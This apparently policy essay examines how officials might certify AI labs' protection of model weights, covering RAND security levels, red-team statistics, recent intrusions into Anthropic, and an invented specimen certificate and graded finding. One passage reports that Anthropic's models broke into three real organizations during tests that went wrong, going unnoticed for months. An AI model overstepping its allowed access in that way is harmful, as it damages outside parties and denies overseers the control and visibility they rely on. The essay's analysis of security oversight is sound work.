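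Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft at the Washington Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a summary of the Post's reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic told the Post that Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed.

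Whether Anthropic was "secure" that month depends on what someone means by the word:

| Claim an official might have certified | After the intrusion |
|---|---|
| Nobody in this intrusion reached the weights | True, by Anthropic's account |
| Outsiders cannot enter the company's systems | False |
| Outsiders have not read staff discussions of advanced models | False, by Cathedral's account |
| The company notices intruders | Partly true, since its monitoring flagged "some" of the activity |

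The Slack messages about advanced models could matter even if the weights are safe. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from RAND, a research institute that often works for the American military, identifies 44 ways to steal the know-how behind AI systems. Someone can give away some of it in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen visible. Neither company has disclosed whether the messages contained any such know-how.

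A certificate about weights would also have missed an April 2026 incident described in the blogger's commentary. Contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which the company had not released to the public. They could use that model without permission for about two weeks. They never had the weights, so a certificate saying "nobody has copied the weights" would still have been true.

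Citing the October intrusion, an unnamed Trump administration official told the Post that "potentially, the Chinese aren't far behind". That is a reasonable worry about Anthropic's defenses in general. But the intrusion is weak evidence about whether the weights are secure, because Cathedral was a small company that had a few days and got into a different part of the network.

When people repeat a security claim, they can easily leave out its limits. In June, according to Tom's Hardware, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The quotation spread online as a story that the model had hacked the NSA. But the government had authorized the test and combined the model with other tools. An official then told the Associated Press that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours,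 but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

### Levels named after attackers

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND proposed a way to state the scope of a security claim. Their report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defines five security levels by the attacker each one should stop. They identified 38 ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

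| Level | Attacker it should stop | What such an attacker might have |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence services | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
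| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

"Secure against a nation-state" could mean either SL4 or SL5, and SL5 assumes an attacker with a hundred times the budget. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* judged that a company could not yet reach SL5 and would need help from the national security agencies to do so.

Others have since tried to turn the top level into requirements. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), last updated in June, adapts NIST's catalog of security controls for government computer systems into 43 controls in ten families. This first version covers buildings, hardware and staff, because companies that want SL5 by 2028 or 2029 have to start on those now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a task force that is working toward the same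 goal and counts insiders and suppliers among the threats. Nevo calls for a national program to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

In July 2026, the RAND study of know-how added five parallel levels for protecting it, which RAND calls "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Anthropic has moved away from fixed levels. In its current policy, it asks developers to make "a strong argument" that thieves will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It still uses "RAND SL4" as a rough guide for the most dangerous models, but lists it as a recommendation for the whole industry and does not promise to reach it alone.

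An inspector can check whether a company has installed 43 controls, but a company could install all of them and still have its weights stolen. A level defined by an attacker, such as SL4, describes what the government wants to know, but nobody can observe whether a company has reached it until someone attacks. A company could also drop a level without changing anything, because attackers' abilities change. Nevo expects AI to strengthen groups with few resources, so an operation that took a hundred experts in 2024 may soon take far fewer.

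### Why this is harder than certifying a missing bomb

The Pakistan certificates were about a physical object on a particular day. To certify that a company can resist a foreign intelligence service, an official has to predict the result of attacks that nobody has tried yet.

The defender also has to block every route, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a company has a 99 percent chance (an invented figure) of blocking each of RAND's 38 kinds of attack, and that the attacks succeed or fail independently. Its chance of blocking all of them is 0.99 to the power of 38, or about 68 percent. This is only an illustration, since real attacks are not independent and a good attacker would look for the weakest route first.

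Testing helps less than one might expect. If a friendly "red team" attacks a company ten times and always fails, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After thirty straight failures, the upper limit would be about 10 percent. Both figures assume that the red team is as good as the real attacker and that nothing has changed since the test.

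AI companies constantly change their systems. They add data centers and cloud providers, and the August risk report warns that new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies. The Next Web notes that Claude now writes a large majority of the code Anthropic adds to its production software. An assessment from March may describe a system that no longer exists in May. A company's weights also become more tempting to steal as its models improve, a point Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* makes about Mythos.

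A successful theft may also never be discovered. A stolen bomb core would be missing, but SecurityWeek points out that a skilled attacker could copy the weights without altering the original file.

Recent incidents suggest this worry is realistic. When Anthropic's models broke into three real organizations during tests that had gone wrong, two of the organizations told the company they had not noticed, according to PBS. Anthropic had not noticed either. The Office of Rep. Casar complained in a letter to the company that the earliest incident, in April 2026, went undetected for about three months. A mistake can also prevent the logging an investigator would need. For eleven months, Anthropic ran its vendors' traffic without its filters against biological weapons, and the setting responsible also stopped the filters from logging what they would have caught.

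Inspectors or a test explosion might eventually expose a false certificate about Pakistan's nuclear program, but a false certificate about the security of model weights could go undetected for years. In the meantime, people would take the lack of any reported theft as confirmation.

### Two specimen texts

Here is the certificate that a legislator in a hurry might ask for. The company is invented.

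> I certify that Example AI can protect the weights of its frontier models from theft by foreign intelligence services.

The other example is a graded finding on the same company. Its middle grade, "concern", comes from the compliance report and means there is doubt but not proof.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Finding | Against criminal syndicates: protected. Against ordinary operations by a leading intelligence service: concern. Against a top-priority operation by such a service: not protected. |
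| Scope | The weights of two named models at three data centers. This finding does not cover algorithmic know-how, customer data, or copies held by a cloud partner that assessors did not visit. |
| Date | The systems as they stood on November 2, 2026. |
| Attacker assumed | For the middle grade, a hundred experts with a year and $10 million, but no recruited employee who has access to the weights. |
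| Tests done | A government red team made 12 attempts over six weeks. One reached a server from which it could have copied the weights. The company fixed the flaw, and a second attempt failed. Company monitoring missed five of the 12. |
| Confidence | High for criminal syndicates. Moderate for intelligence services, because the red team had six weeks instead of a year. |
| Dissent | The NSA's assessors would have graded the company "not protected" against ordinary operations. Their letter is attached without changes. |
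| Annex | Identifies the flaw and the attempts that monitoring missed. The signer confirms that nothing in it would lower a grade above. |
| Expiry | January 31, 2027, or earlier if the company adds a data center, loosens access to the weights or discovers a theft. |

A member of Congress who reads the graded finding can learn that a foreign intelligence service might well succeed, that assessors left out one location, and that the experts disagree. The certificate would hide all of this, and an official could sign it on the same evidence by deciding that a concern does not count as a failure.

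### The old failures, tried on both texts

**Reading a key word narrowly** would damage the certificate most. The signer could take "can protect" to mean only that the company has protections, or "foreign intelligence services" to mean an ordinary operation by a middling service. The graded finding defines its attacker. An official could still narrow the scope line to cover only the best-guarded building, but readers would at least see that.

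Companies can change key words too. Anthropic's policy once recommended its strictest biological safeguards for models that could "significantly help" someone make a new weapon. The test is now whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic judges its models may give significant help but do not meet the new test. There may be good reasons for the change, but it also affects the level of security the policy recommends for developers' model weights, because meeting the biological test is one of the reasons it gives for security near SL4.

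Congress could easily mix policy with facts in the certificate by adding the words "and that continued federal use of its models is in the national interest". That would repeat the problem with the fourth Iran condition, because a refusal to certify could mean that the weights were unsafe or only that the President disliked the company. The graded finding avoids this because assessors make no judgment about contracts, which an official can decide on separately.

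The secret annex poses a harder problem here than it did in the compliance report. State had little reason in 2019 to hide the intelligence agencies' main judgment on Iran, but a lab's unrepaired flaws are what a spy wants to know, so those details belong in the annex. Officials could then publish a comforting grade and put the facts that undermine it in the annex. The graded finding requires the signer to declare that this has not happened, and cleared committee staff can check the declaration. The certificate gives no reasons, so all of the evidence would stay out of public view.

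Either text could fail if it carried a **penalty too severe to impose**. If a company that failed had to shut down its models, and the Pentagon depended on those models, officials would find a way to pass it. With grades, Congress could match the response to the problem. A company graded a "concern" might get 60 days to fix the flaw, and one graded a "failure" might have its newest model kept off sensitive government systems. Congress could also allow a waiver, so that an official who needed the company could keep using it without certifying that it was safe.

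Neither text fully protects against a signer who wants a particular answer. Such a signer can make a certificate nearly worthless, as in the earlier example with invented figures for careful and eager signers. The graded finding gives the signer less freedom, because the dissent goes to Congress unaltered and Congress can compare the test results with the grade. But the signer could still hire a weak red team, end the test early, or let the company choose the dates. To prevent this, Congress would have to give those decisions to someone else.

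### What the signer might want

National competition would probably push the signer toward reassurance. Officials who believe the United States is in a race with China will not want to announce that its leading developer can't keep Chinese spies out, especially if that strengthens calls to slow the developer down. The same belief could instead lead an official to warn about poor security, if he thinks China is about to take the lead through theft.

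Government contracts create a more ordinary conflict of interest. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies buy AI models and don't want to lose access to them. Anthropic tested Mythos on sensitive government systems together with intelligence agencies, according to the official who spoke to the Associated Press. If those agencies later had to judge Anthropic's security, they would be judging a partner and might be too lenient. A company that had quarreled with the administration might be judged too harshly.

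An agency may also want more power. If Congress told CAISI or the NSA to inspect labs, alarming findings would help the agency get a larger budget and stronger legal authority. An office that hoped to keep voluntary access to the companies might instead avoid offending them. In its June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) asked that frontier developers answer to a government agency "with the authority to act on the results". The proposal may be sincere, but a large company could also gain from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

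Outside assessors have interests as well. Irregular helped create the RAND levels and also worked with Anthropic on the company's review of its models' break-ins. It may be one of the best-qualified firms for the work, but it might also want to be hired again. Anthropic's policy addresses this problem, at least for reviews of its risk reports, by excluding reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or whose success depends entirely on working with such companies.

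Because these motives conflict, it is harder to adjust for bias in a lab certificate than in one on Pakistan, where everyone knew the White House wanted to continue the aid. Congress could reduce the problem by having one agency choose the testers and another write the finding, and by keeping the office that buys the models out of both tasks.

### When one sentence is enough

The simple certificate has advantages. A contracting officer has to decide whether to buy a model, and a finding of "moderate confidence" doesn't settle that. A yes-or-no condition also gives the company a definite target. If a contract requires a certificate and nobody signs one, the government can stop paying. If a report instead raised a "concern", the company could argue for months about what it had to do in response.

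The certificate also probably wouldn't help attackers much if officials published only the grades, since Anthropic has already announced that its protections don't extend to the most capable states. The full graded finding, even without its annex, would show a foreign service that six weeks of testing had found a way in and that monitoring missed five of 12 attempts. Officials could share those numbers only with the committees.

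The main objection is that "can protect" covers too much for one signature. Officials can honestly give a plain yes or no to smaller questions that an inspector can check. For example:

> On November 2, 2026, government inspectors confirmed that two people had to approve every copy of the weights of Example AI's two frontier models at the three data centers they visited.

An official could sign that statement without predicting anything, and another inspector could show if it was wrong. A contract could require several such statements, while Congress received the graded finding on whether the controls would stop a spy. But people might treat a completed checklist as proof that the company is secure. A company could pass every item and still be vulnerable if a vendor's sales software turned out to provide a path to the model weights.

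### Where the comparison with treaties fails

The most important difference from arms control is that a lab can cooperate with its inspectors. Iran told inspectors that nothing had happened at Turquzabad, and Pakistan's President Zia lied about enrichment. An AI company usually wants to protect its weights from theft, so it has reason to let a friendly team attack its systems and find weaknesses before a real attacker does. American scientists got their instruments next to a Soviet nuclear test in 1988 after years of argument, but a lab could allow comparable access every few months.

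Cooperation would also let the government measure how good its assessors are, which was almost impossible with foreign weapons programs. With the company's consent, a separate team could plant 20 harmless weaknesses in its systems before an assessment. If the assessors found 16, Congress would know they miss about one in five, and could guess how often they might pass an insecure company. The planted weaknesses might be easier to find than real ones, so the share of real weaknesses missed could be higher.

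Congress also has legal power over an American company that it never had over the Soviet Union. It could require the company to give access and preserve records, and it could protect employees who object. Anthropic already promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees and to protect those who report violations of its policy, though an employer's promise is weaker than a law. Those employees could catch a misleading report sooner than Congress could.

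A lab's cooperation has limits. It wants to protect its weights, but it may also want to look secure while spending less on security, and it may hide weaknesses if admitting them would lose it a contract. Harsher penalties will give it more reason to hide them, as they do for a state under arms control inspection.

Arms treaty inspectors examine the country that might cheat. In AI security, a foreign intelligence service that takes no part in the inspection can steal model weights even from an honest and careful lab. Inspectors may have the lab's full cooperation and still learn nothing about an attack method that the service is saving for later.
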